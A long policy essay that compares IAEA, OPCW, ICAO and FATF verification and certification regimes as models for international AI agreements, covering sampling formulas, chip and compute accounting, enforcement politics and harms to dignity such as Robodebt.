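These numbers are compromises, like the 3 square metres for a prisoner. The Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg of plutonium, but the IAEA's figure allows for losses in manufacturing. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg, as Moore (2025) points out in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*. He estimates that the IAEA would have to inspect about twice as often if it did the same, which makes any change a political fight over money. The monthly goal is also loose, because a country with plutonium metal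 could finish the parts for a bomb two weeks before the inspectors were due.

### How many containers to check

Inspectors rarely have time to measure everything, so they check a random sample. The IAEA's formula for its size is:

n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

N is the number of items in the store, and d is the number a cheater would have to empty to obtain one significant quantity. β is the accepted chance that inspectors miss all of the emptied items.

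Suppose a store has 200 containers, each with 1 kg of plutonium, and somebody has emptied eight. If inspectors check n containers at random, the chance of missing any given empty one is 1 − n/200, and the chance of missing all eight is about (1 − n/200)⁸. Setting this to 10% gives n = 200 × (1 − 0.1^(1/8)), or about 50. Inspectors who check about a quarter of the store therefore have a 90% chance of finding at least one empty container.

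Lee, Kim and colleagues (2022) round the formula's result up to 51 items in *Investigation of Revised Sampling Method for on-site National Safeguards Inspection*. An exact calculation gives 50. According to *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, the two calculations never differ by more than three items in cases that matter for safeguards.

The threshold matters much more. If the significant quantity were 4 kg, a cheater would need to empty only four containers, and inspectors would have to check 88. Inspectors also accept a greater risk of missing a diversion when the material is less dangerous. *IAEA Sampling Plan* (Geist, 2017), a training guide from Los Alamos National Laboratory, gives the example of a power station with 100 assemblies of low-enriched fuel, from which a cheater would have to take 15. Inspectors count all 100 but measure only five to have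 a 50% chance of detection.

The formula assumes that inspectors will notice a fault in any container they check. A thief could instead replace 40 g of plutonium in each of the 200 containers with another powder, which also yields 8 kg. A detector that shows only whether plutonium is present would miss this, and so would a measurement accurate to within 10%, because only 4% is missing. Laboratory analysis accurate to 1% would expose the theft, so inspectors at fuel plants combine quick checks with a few precise ones.

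### Inspecting the chemical industry

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has a harder job in one respect, because many ingredients of chemical weapons are ordinary industrial products. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both ballpoint ink and mustard gas. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, therefore bans toxic chemicals based on their intended use. It lists those of most concern and requires companies that handle more than set amounts to declare them through their governments.

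OPCW inspectors routinely visit private factories, including many that nobody suspects of a violation. They can set their analytical equipment to report only chemicals on the OPCW's list, so it doesn't reveal the factory's other products. Inspectors of AI models could similarly use software that reports only whether a model has broken an agreed rule.

Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a challenge inspection in another member's territory. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, note that inspectors can set out at 12 hours' notice and that the accused country can't refuse them. No country has ever requested one. The accuser would have to reveal some of its intelligence and risk a similar demand in return, and if the inspectors found nothing, the accused could claim to be innocent.

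The power may still deter some cheating. But Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), conclude that verification shouldn't depend on one country's willingness to accuse another. They propose that inspections be triggered automatically by unusual patterns of computing. That would remove the diplomatic obstacle but create false alarms. The IAEA's statistical tests usually allow a false-alarm rate of up to 5%. At that rate, monthly checks of 100 data centres would produce about five false alarms a month.

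### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectors. Members share information voluntarily and are supposed to settle suspicions by consulting one another.

The Soviet Union helped to write the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Other countries learned the extent of the programme only when scientists defected about ten years later, and Russia admitted it in 1992. Members of the convention later negotiated a system of inspections, but the United States rejected it in 2001, partly to protect companies' trade secrets.

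Iraq's example makes it doubtful that inspectors would have caught the Soviet Union, since inspectors with access only to declared laboratories might have missed the secret ones. But cheating is riskier for a country that has to declare its laboratories and admit visitors, and the Soviet government would have found it harder to keep outsiders away from Sverdlovsk.

### Who acts on a finding

The IAEA and the OPCW can directly punish a country only by withdrawing some of its membership privileges. They report serious violations to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force unless one of its five permanent members vetoes the decision.

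| Case | How the violation came to light | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, nuclear | Inspections after a lost war | Inspectors dismantled the programme on the Security Council's orders |
| Soviet Union, biological | Defectors | No UN penalty |
| Iran, nuclear | An exiled opposition group, in 2002 | UN sanctions, then a deal in 2015 |
| Syria, chemical | Attacks on its own population | Loss of voting rights in the OPCW; Russia blocked tougher action |

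Routine inspection didn't uncover any of these violations, but it can still be useful, because a list of violations leaves out governments that never cheated for fear of being caught. In 1992, IAEA samples also showed that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it had declared, but North Korea refused further access and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

After a tip-off, inspectors confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations, and the resulting sanctions led to negotiations. Under the 2015 deal, Iran limited its enrichment and accepted much closer inspection in return for relief from sanctions. The United States withdrew in 2018, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was complying, and Iran then gradually stopped keeping to the limits. In June 2025 the IAEA's board again found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites the next day and the United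 States did so later that month, both without the Security Council's approval.

Wasil (2024) concludes in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* from the cases of Iran and Syria that enforcement depends on the great powers. This is a serious problem for AI because the United States and China are among the countries most likely to be inspected, and both have a veto on the UN Security Council.

### Which tools could transfer?

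Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, avoids the question of whether AI needs its own IAEA. She looks at 24 of the agency's tools one by one and asks how feasible an AI version would be, considering the technology, the institutions, the politics and the time it would take. She discusses three in detail:

- High feasibility: a public database of news, research papers, shipping records and company announcements about AI. The IAEA has a similar database for nuclear activities, which software updates twice a day and analysts correct by hand. Researchers could build one for AI without any government's consent.
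- Medium feasibility: voluntary reports. AI companies already publish some test results and could add incidents, outside audits and summaries of their computing.
- Low feasibility: a full inventory of the hardware in each data centre, which companies would submit confidentially. Somebody would need the authority to demand it.

The most feasible tools are the weakest against a determined cheater. A database of public information would probably miss a secret training run, and a company with something to hide would leave it out of a voluntary report. Nuclear accounting starts from a compulsory inventory, which inspectors need in order to tell what is missing. Krawec gives a compulsory inventory of AI chips a low rating because no organisation can require one, not because chips are hard to count.

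### An AI equivalent of 8 kilograms

Inspectors would also need to know how much hardware or computing could go missing before it mattered. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses a rough threshold of thousands of advanced chips running for several months. For example, 5,000 chips running for 90 days provide 450,000 chip-days, enough for about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is slightly above the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

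This threshold would become outdated much faster than the 8 kg threshold for plutonium. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes little, but developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. If their methods became twice as efficient every year, a limit of 10²⁶ operations would have to fall to about 3 × 10²⁴ within five years to cover models of the same capability. Inspectors would then need access to many smaller data centres.

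Timeliness would also be a problem. Inspectors would have a chance to stop a training run that lasts three months, but once it is over, somebody can copy the finished model in hours. Removing plutonium from a store leaves a shortfall that inspectors can measure, whereas copying a model leaves the original in place.

A limit on what a model can do, such as how much it helps an amateur make a dangerous virus, would be closer to the actual risk than a limit on computing. But Singapore and South Korea couldn't always get the same score from the same model on 12 office tasks, and a virus test would be harder to agree on. It would probably be most practical to use the amount of computing to decide which models to inspect, and tests to decide what may happen to them. The limit on computing could then be fairly crude, since crossing it would lead to an inspection and not a penalty.

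### Accounting for chips

Chips are easier to inspect than data or code, because they are physical objects that take up space and use electricity. Baker and colleagues adapted the IAEA's approach and concluded that an inspector would have to establish four things:

1. The country trained and ran its declared models in the way it says.
2. Those models meet the agreed rules.
3. Known data centres did no other large-scale work.
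4. The country has no hidden data centres.

The last two address the gap that Iraq exploited. A country that wants to cheat will get around whichever of the four is easiest to evade, so excellent checks on declared models achieve little if it can hide a data centre.

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of checks, each of which could in principle cover all four points.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
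|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep a protected record of what they run | Present chips may not withstand a government's attempts to tamper with them |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have examined copy the traffic between chips | The strongest versions need new hardware |
| Sensors | Power meters and similar devices show how hard the chips are working | Readings are approximate |
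| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations confidentially | A small, loyal team may keep quiet |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and compare their answers | Staff may lie well |
| Intelligence agencies | Other countries use satellites, spies and intercepted messages | Third parties can't easily check the evidence |

If each of the six layers had a 40% chance of catching a violation and the layers were independent, a cheater would escape all of them about 5% of the time (0.6⁶). But a government that can frighten its engineers weakens whistleblowing and interviews at the same time, so the real figure could be much higher. The layers that rely on people could start soonest. Baker and colleagues expected the technical layers to remain open to evasion until researchers had made substantial progress.

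The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI, describes several simple physical checks in the *Summary* of its 2024 paper on verification. Inspectors could count chips, look for tampering and install cameras almost immediately. Timing the signals a chip exchanges with several servers could also help to verify its location, since signals take longer to travel further. A government could defeat that check by extracting the chip's secret key and using it elsewhere.

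The IAEA's sampling formula would also work for computing. Suppose a data centre runs 100,000 chips for 90 days and logs everything they do. Inspectors divide the 9 million chip-days into 10,000 segments of 900 each. A forbidden training run of 450,000 chip-days, disguised in the log as ordinary customer service, would fill 500 segments. For a 90% chance of picking at least one of them, inspectors need a sample of 10,000 × (1 − 0.1^(1/500)), or 46. They would rerun those 46 segments on computers that both sides trust, which would take about 460 chips 90 days, and check whether the results matched the log.

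As with the containers, this assumes that inspectors would recognise a false segment when they saw one. It also assumes that the log is complete. Power meters could reveal computing that the operator left out, but the forbidden run is only 5% of the total, so a 5% error in the estimate could hide all of it. Measurement error would be a problem at large data centres, as it is at large plutonium plants.

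### Which agreements could countries verify?

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, is fairly optimistic. It judged that countries could already verify agreements to pool resources for a shared AI project and, to some extent, agreements to share chips or knowledge about risks. They could not yet verify rules on what happens inside data centres, but probably could after five years of serious effort. This would require special hardware in data centres and a neutral data centre where both sides could run confidential checks. The report made deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers could spread a training run over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency.

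Its forecast for AI in weapons was much less optimistic, with only limited verification expected even after five years. An army's drones move around, contain military secrets and don't need a data centre to choose a target. The Shenzhen understanding on human control of military decisions is therefore among the hardest to verify.

### Why chips say little about dignity

Chip monitoring is best suited to rules about large models, such as a limit on training or a duty to test for dangerous abilities before release, but many violations of dignity and fairness need hardly any computing. Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, relied on averages that an office computer could calculate. A program that ranks job applicants unfairly may also run on a single machine. Baker and colleagues leave small-scale computing out of their scheme, partly because monitoring it would intrude on ordinary users.

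An AI agent that handles benefits claims and is built on a large model would run in a monitored data centre, but the records there would not show whether a refused claimant could reach somebody with the power to change the decision. To find out, an inspector would have to call the benefits office and try to reach that person.

If countries agreed on a test for degrading answers, monitoring could show that a company had run it on the same model it offers to the public, but not whether the test was a good measure of dignity. Baker and colleagues make the same point about safety rules, where inspectors can confirm that a model scored below a limit without knowing whether the limit makes anyone safer.

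### Who would do the inspecting?

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 had no international inspectorate, and the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other. For 13 years, up to 30 American inspectors lived next to a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and checked what left its gates. Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah.

At a two-day research event in April 2026, several teams analysed a database of arms control agreements from Uppsala University. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues found that the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 verification arrangements between two countries. In agreements with more members, an international body handled verification in 47% of cases. Institutions also carried out nine of the 13 "challenge" inspections that the agreements provided for.

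Wan, Miars and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, scored the strength of verification in 31 agreements from 0 to 100. The Biological Weapons Convention scored 19, while START I, a 1991 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on long-range nuclear weapons, scored highest, at 59. Treaties on more dangerous weapons scored only about 14 points higher on average. The team attributes the strongest systems mainly to political balance, since each superpower wanted to inspect the other and could offer access in return.

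The scores depend on weights the team chose, and they measure what treaties allow, not how much cheating inspectors caught. Many of the two-country agreements also involve the same pair of rivals. Still, the history suggests that the United States and China would start by inspecting each other, while a worldwide agreement would need an organisation.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose an inspection system for AI, with continuous monitoring of electricity, chip exports and cloud services, and visits when something looks wrong. Hiring inspectors would be difficult. They estimate that nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also limits most staff to seven years, so it regularly loses experienced people.

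### The case against an "IAEA for AI"

The IAEA is a poor precedent for the countries that matter most. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows five countries, including the United States and China, to keep nuclear weapons. They accept inspections only at facilities that the IAEA selects from a list they provide. A similar exemption for the leaders in AI would leave out most of the AI models that worry people, while countries that have never trained such a model would still have to file reports.

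The original bargain may also be hard to repeat. Countries gave up nuclear weapons partly in return for help with nuclear power, and they had seen what the bombs did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Wasil notes that experts still disagree about whether and when AI could cause a catastrophe. Participants at the Barbados summit where Guterres spoke proposed regional pools of chips for poorer countries, which might be something to offer in return. That offer would be worth less to the United States and China, which have plenty of chips.

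The IAEA also took 40 years after its founding to reach the Additional Protocol, whereas Guterres wants a framework within a year. Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI's abilities to change significantly every 6 to 24 months, so inspectors would constantly have to revise their methods. They add that chemical inspectors look for particular substances, while AI inspectors would have to judge whether an ability was dangerous. This overstates the difference a little, because whether thiodiglycol is harmless also depends on what its owner plans to do with it, but an OPCW inspector can at least identify the chemical with certainty.

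Baker and colleagues warn that inspection could leak secrets, slow innovation and concentrate power in whoever controls the monitoring. They suggest limiting inspection to very large amounts of computing and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

These are stronger arguments against copying the IAEA than against inspecting AI at all. Wasil suggests that an agreement might be needed only until researchers learn how to control advanced AI, which could take 10, 30 or 50 years. An inspectorate could give them that time even if countries eventually abandoned it. If governments won't let foreign inspectors into their data centres even for that long, an international body could take the more modest role of reviewing national regulators, which would oversee the companies.

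## Aviation safety and money-laundering reviews as a model

Two international bodies, one covering aviation safety and the other anti-money-laundering controls, already grade each country's regulator and leave it to oversee the companies. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed the same design for AI, partly because foreign inspectors would then have little need to see a developer's secrets.

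### How ICAO audits a regulator

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, writes minimum standards for aircraft, pilots and airports but leaves licensing to governments. Each government certifies its own airlines, and the Chicago Convention of 1944 obliges other governments to recognise those certificates if the certifying country's requirements meet ICAO's minimum. A country that lets a foreign airline land therefore relies on foreign inspectors' work.

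Accidents rose in the late 1980s and 1990s, and in 1999 ICAO began to audit the regulators:

1. The government answers ICAO's "protocol questions" online. ICAO's *USOAP CMA Workshop* (2024) explains that it marks each one satisfactory, not satisfactory or not applicable, and attaches evidence.
2. ICAO chooses which countries to audit by looking at earlier results, the amount of air traffic and progress on known problems. Its auditors then check the answers.
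3. Each failed question produces a finding, which ICAO closes only after it has verified that the government fixed the problem.
4. If the failure puts flights at immediate risk, ICAO declares a "significant safety concern".

ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* covers 2022 to 2024, when the audit had 790 questions. The questions fall under eight "critical elements" of a good regulator. A country's score is the share of applicable questions with a satisfactory answer. For example, if 650 questions apply to a country and it has satisfactory answers to 455, it scores 70%.

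| Critical element | World average, 2024 | Western and Central Africa, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Detailed regulations | 74.9% | 77.8% |
| An authority with staff and money | 72.6% | 71.2% |
| Qualified technical staff | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| Guidance and tools for inspectors | 71.7% | 65.7% |
| Licensing and certification | 74.0% | 58.4% |
| Continuing surveillance | 63.1% | 48.5% |
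| Fixing the safety problems found | 57.1% | 35.7% |

Western and Central Africa scores above the world average on aviation law but far below it on fixing safety problems. A parliament can copy a good law in one session, but fixing problems requires trained inspectors every year and a willingness to ground an airline that the government may own.

Every question has the same weight in the overall score, so a country with outdated manuals can score the same as one that hardly inspects its airlines. ICAO also calculates separate scores for each element and for the questions that matter most to safety. ICAO's audit report gives a world average of 68.67% at the end of 2024, while a paper that ICAO (2025) prepared for its assembly gives 67.71%.

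When ICAO compared successive audits of the same countries, 50 scores had risen, by about 21 points on average, and 39 had fallen, by about 15. Fatal accidents have become rarer since 1999, but ICAO attributes part of this to better technology and other safety measures, and too few countries have gone unaudited for a fair comparison. ICAO's *Report on the Evolution of the USOAP CMA* warned that there is no limit on the number of audit questions, which burdens governments, and that scores could come to reflect abilities other than safety oversight.

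### What a bad grade costs an airline

ICAO's members can keep a foreign airline out of their countries, although ICAO itself can't ground one. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses whether foreign regulators meet ICAO's standards. In May 2021 it downgraded Mexico, and until September 2023 Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but not add routes. The FAA had found fault with Mexico's regulator, not with Aeroméxico, but Aeroméxico couldn't add US routes either, which gave a large company a strong reason to press its government for better inspectors.

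The European Union has published a list of banned airlines since 2006, and it can ban one airline or every airline that a country has certified. In June 2026 the list had 154 airlines, according to Euronews' *EU Air Safety List update* (2026). That month the EU removed all Kyrgyz airlines and added Air Express Algeria, as Europe Sun's *European Commission updates EU Air Safety* reports. Recovery can be slow. After an ICAO audit in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went to Kyrgyzstan to train staff, according to Trager and colleagues, but the EU ban lasted another ten years.

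In a survey published with the June update, 75% of Europeans trusted the EU to base the list on safety, without political or economic influence. Only 12% check the list before flying, but the ban still works because it applies to the airline.

### Two grades for every country

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989, sets the international rules against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. Its 40 recommendations require countries, for example, to make banks identify their customers and report suspicious payments. FATF and its regional partners cover about 200 countries and territories. FATF (2013) describes the evaluations of countries as peer reviews, in which officials from several countries assess another.

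The assessment methodology from FATF (2022) rates countries separately on "technical compliance" and "effectiveness". Technical compliance is whether the country has the required laws and powers, with a rating for each of the 40 recommendations. Effectiveness is whether those laws and powers produce results, with a rating from low to high for each of 11 outcomes, such as whether criminals lose their money. A country that has made money laundering a crime but never convicts anyone could do well on technical compliance and badly on effectiveness. Assessors apply the same standard to every country, even where weak courts may explain a bad rating.

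The current round of evaluations began in 2024 and will take six years. Under the FATF's procedures, countries have three years after their evaluation to fix the problems it identified (FATF, 2022). Very poor ratings can lead to an earlier review, for example if a country falls short on at least half of the recommendations or rates low on at least six of the outcomes. After the review, the FATF may put the country on one of two public lists.

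Countries on the grey list have agreed a plan with the FATF and work through it under increased monitoring. The black list is for the most serious cases. In October 2026 it contained Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). The FATF asks all countries to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, such as restricting financial dealings, and to make extra checks on business with Myanmar.

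### Monaco's 28 months

Monaco, a city-state of about 39,000 people with a large private banking industry, went on the grey list in June 2024. A Council of Europe committee had evaluated it in 2022 and found that its authorities seized little criminal money. Monaco's plan included asking other countries more often to trace and seize assets, punishing firms that broke the rules, and giving investigators and prosecutors more staff. In 2025 the EU added Monaco to its own list of high-risk countries, which meant extra checks for its residents at European banks.

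By mid-October 2026, the FATF had found Monaco's plan substantially complete (NEWS.MC, 2026, *Is Monaco still on the FATF grey list?*). At that stage, assessors normally visit the country to confirm that the reforms are in use and likely to last. Monaco left the grey list on 30 October (Brodie, 2026, *Monaco finally exits FATF Grey List in major victory for Principality*), along with Bulgaria, Ivory Coast and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Vietnam stayed on the list, with a warning about its slow reforms (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*).

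These decisions affect banks through national rules. After the October changes, HM Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, issued its *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026), which covers the extra checks that firms must make on customers in high-risk countries.

### What grey-listing costs

*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), written for the International Monetary Fund, estimates that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP, which would be $3.8 billion for a country with a GDP of $50 billion. The estimate is based on data from 89 emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017. It controls for the factors that best predict capital flows or listing, which a machine-learning method selected from many candidates.

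The method can adjust only for measured factors. If a banking scandal frightens investors and leads to a listing, the estimated effect of the listing may include the damage caused by the scandal. The sample also leaves out rich financial centres such as Monaco.

Other researchers found smaller effects or none. Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki (2016) studied payments between banks and found that grey-listed countries received up to 10% fewer payments from abroad but sent as many as before. In 2017 Olga Balakina and colleagues found no general fall in international banking flows to listed countries. These studies measured different things over different periods, so they don't refute the IMF estimate, but 7.6% is too uncertain to treat as the typical effect of grey-listing. Governments seem to fear being listed whatever the true effect, and that may be enough to make them act.

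### Complaints about the lists

Pakistan was on the grey list from 2018 to 2022. Shortly before it left, assessors rated it compliant or largely compliant on 38 of the 40 recommendations, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. Its effectiveness ratings, most of them from 2019, were still low on 10 of the 11 outcomes. It could leave because exit depended on finishing its action plan, not on new effectiveness ratings. In the FATF's defense, the plan itself required results, such as prosecutions, and the FATF now ties its follow-up more closely to specific actions. Even so, laws improve faster than results. Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with the recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012, but add that nobody can easily tell how much money laundering this prevented.

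Pakistan also called its listing political, with some reason. In 2018 China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey reportedly blocked an American-led attempt to list it before two of them gave way. In 2021 India's foreign minister told members of his party that Pakistan was on the list thanks to their government. The FATF decides by consensus, so members can bargain over whether to list a country. In its defence, the FATF publishes its criteria and evaluations, which limits how far its decisions can depart from the evidence, and it has listed influential countries such as Turkey, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. But the largest financial centres have not been listed. In *FATF Unveils New ‘Gray List’ Criteria, Easing Pressure on Poorer Countries*, published by the London think tank RUSI in 2024, RUSI's Tom Keatinge calls for higher standards for the centres that "continue to facilitate global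 illicit flows".

Poor countries have fewer officials to write laws, answer assessors and run the new agencies. FATF (2024) announced criteria that prioritize reviews of FATF members, most high-income countries, and countries with financial assets above $10 billion. The poorest countries are not prioritized unless they pose a significant risk. This seems fair, though criminals may notice which countries now face less pressure.

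The harm to ordinary people is harder to fix. A bank that fears a fine may close the accounts of a whole group of customers instead of checking each one. In 2013 Barclays said it would close the account of Dahabshiil, a company that many Somalis in Britain used to send money to their families, and Dahabshiil had to go to court to delay the closure. Governments can also use the FATF as a pretext. After a critical FATF evaluation, Turkey passed a law in 2020 that let its interior minister suspend the staff of charities under investigation for terrorism.

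The FATF has since told countries to apply only focused and proportionate measures to charities, and to use simpler checks where the risk is low. Its methodology also treats widespread lack of access to banking as a risk factor. People without accounts use cash, which is harder to trace, so closing accounts can make laundering easier to hide. But banks still risk more by accepting a bad customer than by rejecting a good one. Chinese chatbot companies face a similar imbalance when they decide which questions to refuse.

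### Certifying countries for AI

Trager and colleagues would create an International AI Organization to do for AI what ICAO and the FATF do in their fields. It would work like this:

1. The organisation and national regulators agree on minimum standards for civilian AI.
2. The organisation certifies countries, not companies, if they have put the standards into law and can enforce them.
3. Certified countries refuse to import products that use AI from uncertified ones.
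4. They also refuse to export advanced chips and other AI inputs to uncertified countries.

For example, a standard might require countries to license developers, data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips, and models that take more than 10²⁴ operations to train. A data centre with 1,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would reach the training limit in 29 days. Small countries could ask the organisation to monitor their companies.

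The most original part of the proposal is an option to make the trade bans a condition of certification. Normally, each country decides whether to punish a rule-breaker and is tempted to leave this to others. Under this option, a country that kept trading with an uncertified partner would lose its own certificate, so enforcement would be the default. The drawback is that if one important market left, every remaining member would have to stop trading with it or leave too, which could lead to a series of departures.

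World Trade Organization rules let countries restrict trade to protect life or security. Trager and colleagues think the bans would probably pass the necessity test if they reduced the risks and no milder measure was reasonably available. But a dispute might never end, because the organisation's appeal body has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019.

### Could countries agree on the standards?

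In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary of the plan, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest that a few major players could begin with partial agreement. Aviation had an easier start because no government gains from plane crashes, whereas the leaders in AI may gain from moving faster than their rivals. The powers that recently endorsed human control of AI haven't agreed on what such control means.

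Countries might agree more easily on how a regulator should work, for example that it should have trained staff, be able to enter premises and fix the problems it finds. But a regulator can enforce bad rules efficiently. The Cyberspace Administration of China tests chatbots before launch, keeps a public register and punishes violations, so it might score well on ICAO's eight elements. The United States would probably fail the first element, because it has a "morally binding" promise from its leading developers instead of the licensing law the proposal calls for. A certifier that passed China and failed the United States on these grounds would soon lose American support.

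### Who controls the supply chain?

The export ban has some force because chip supply is so concentrated. Nvidia designs most of the chips that train leading models, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits. A handful of governments could therefore make it hard for an uncertified country to get these chips. But they couldn't stop it from using models that anyone can download, and a ban would give it a reason to make its own chips, as China is doing under American export controls.

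The import ban is much harder to enforce. A customs officer can count chips in a crate but can't see whether the engineer who designed a washing machine used a model from an uncertified country. The importer could sign a declaration but may not know either. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export controls would have to change. A ban limited to AI services and to products that contain a model, such as cars or medical devices, would be easier to check.

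### Would powerful states accept exclusion?

In 2022, Russian airlines kept flying hundreds of leased foreign aircraft after the planes lost their foreign safety certificates. The EU banned 21 of the airlines on safety grounds, and ICAO declared a significant safety concern. At the end of 2024, Russia was still one of six countries with an unresolved concern. Western sanctions had already closed much of the world to Russian airlines, so ICAO's finding did them little further harm, and they could still fly at home and to friendly countries.

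The size of the home market matters for AI too. Suppose a developer in a small country sells 90% of its services abroad, and one in a large country sells 30% abroad. If certified countries buy two-thirds of each developer's exports, exclusion from those markets would cut the first developer's sales by 60% and the second's by 20%. The first developer will press its government for certification, as Aeroméxico had reason to do. The second may prefer to lose the sales and avoid the rules. The United States and China have the largest AI industries and could stay out with the least harm.

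Trager and colleagues recognise that powerful states' interests differ more over AI than over aviation or nuclear power. They suggest reserving seats on the board for the countries with the most advanced AI, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. That would make these countries more willing to join and less likely to receive a bad grade.

### Would this suit dignity better?

A regulator can deal with harms that need hardly any computing power. It can visit a welfare office, read refusal letters and order repayment. Countries could keep their own stricter ideas of dignity, as Germany did with laser games, while an international body checked only that the regulator enforced a shared minimum. ICAO's method would translate into questions like these:

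| Element | Question for a regulator of benefits software | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Do refused claimants have a right to the real reason and to a person who can change the decision? | The statute |
| Staff | Can inspectors rerun a claim with one fact changed? | A practical test |
| Surveillance | Does the regulator visit offices that nobody has complained about? | A year's inspection records |
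| Fixing problems | How many wrongly refused claimants received their money within 90 days? | A random sample of payments |

New York's hiring law shows why the last two rows matter, because an audit of the statute alone would have missed how little the city enforced it.

Robodebt is a more worrying case, because the government itself ran the scheme. Australia had independent courts and an ombudsman, so a review of its formal institutions would have rated it well. The ombudsman investigated in 2017 but didn't rule on whether the debts were legal, and the scheme continued for two more years. The royal commission later found that officials had misled the ombudsman's office. To find the problem, an international assessor would have had to look at results, as the FATF does when it assesses effectiveness, for example by checking whether 200 randomly chosen people owed the money.

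The enforcement part of this design suits dignity less well. Countries ban badly supervised airlines because the planes land at their own airports, and they watch each other's banks because dirty money crosses borders. An AI agent that humiliates benefits claimants in one country does no harm in another, so foreign governments have little reason to give up trade over it. Refusing to sell chips to that country could also hurt its hospitals and universities, and perhaps the claimants. Restricting market access would work better for hiring software and chatbots sold abroad, because the importing country's own citizens would be at risk.
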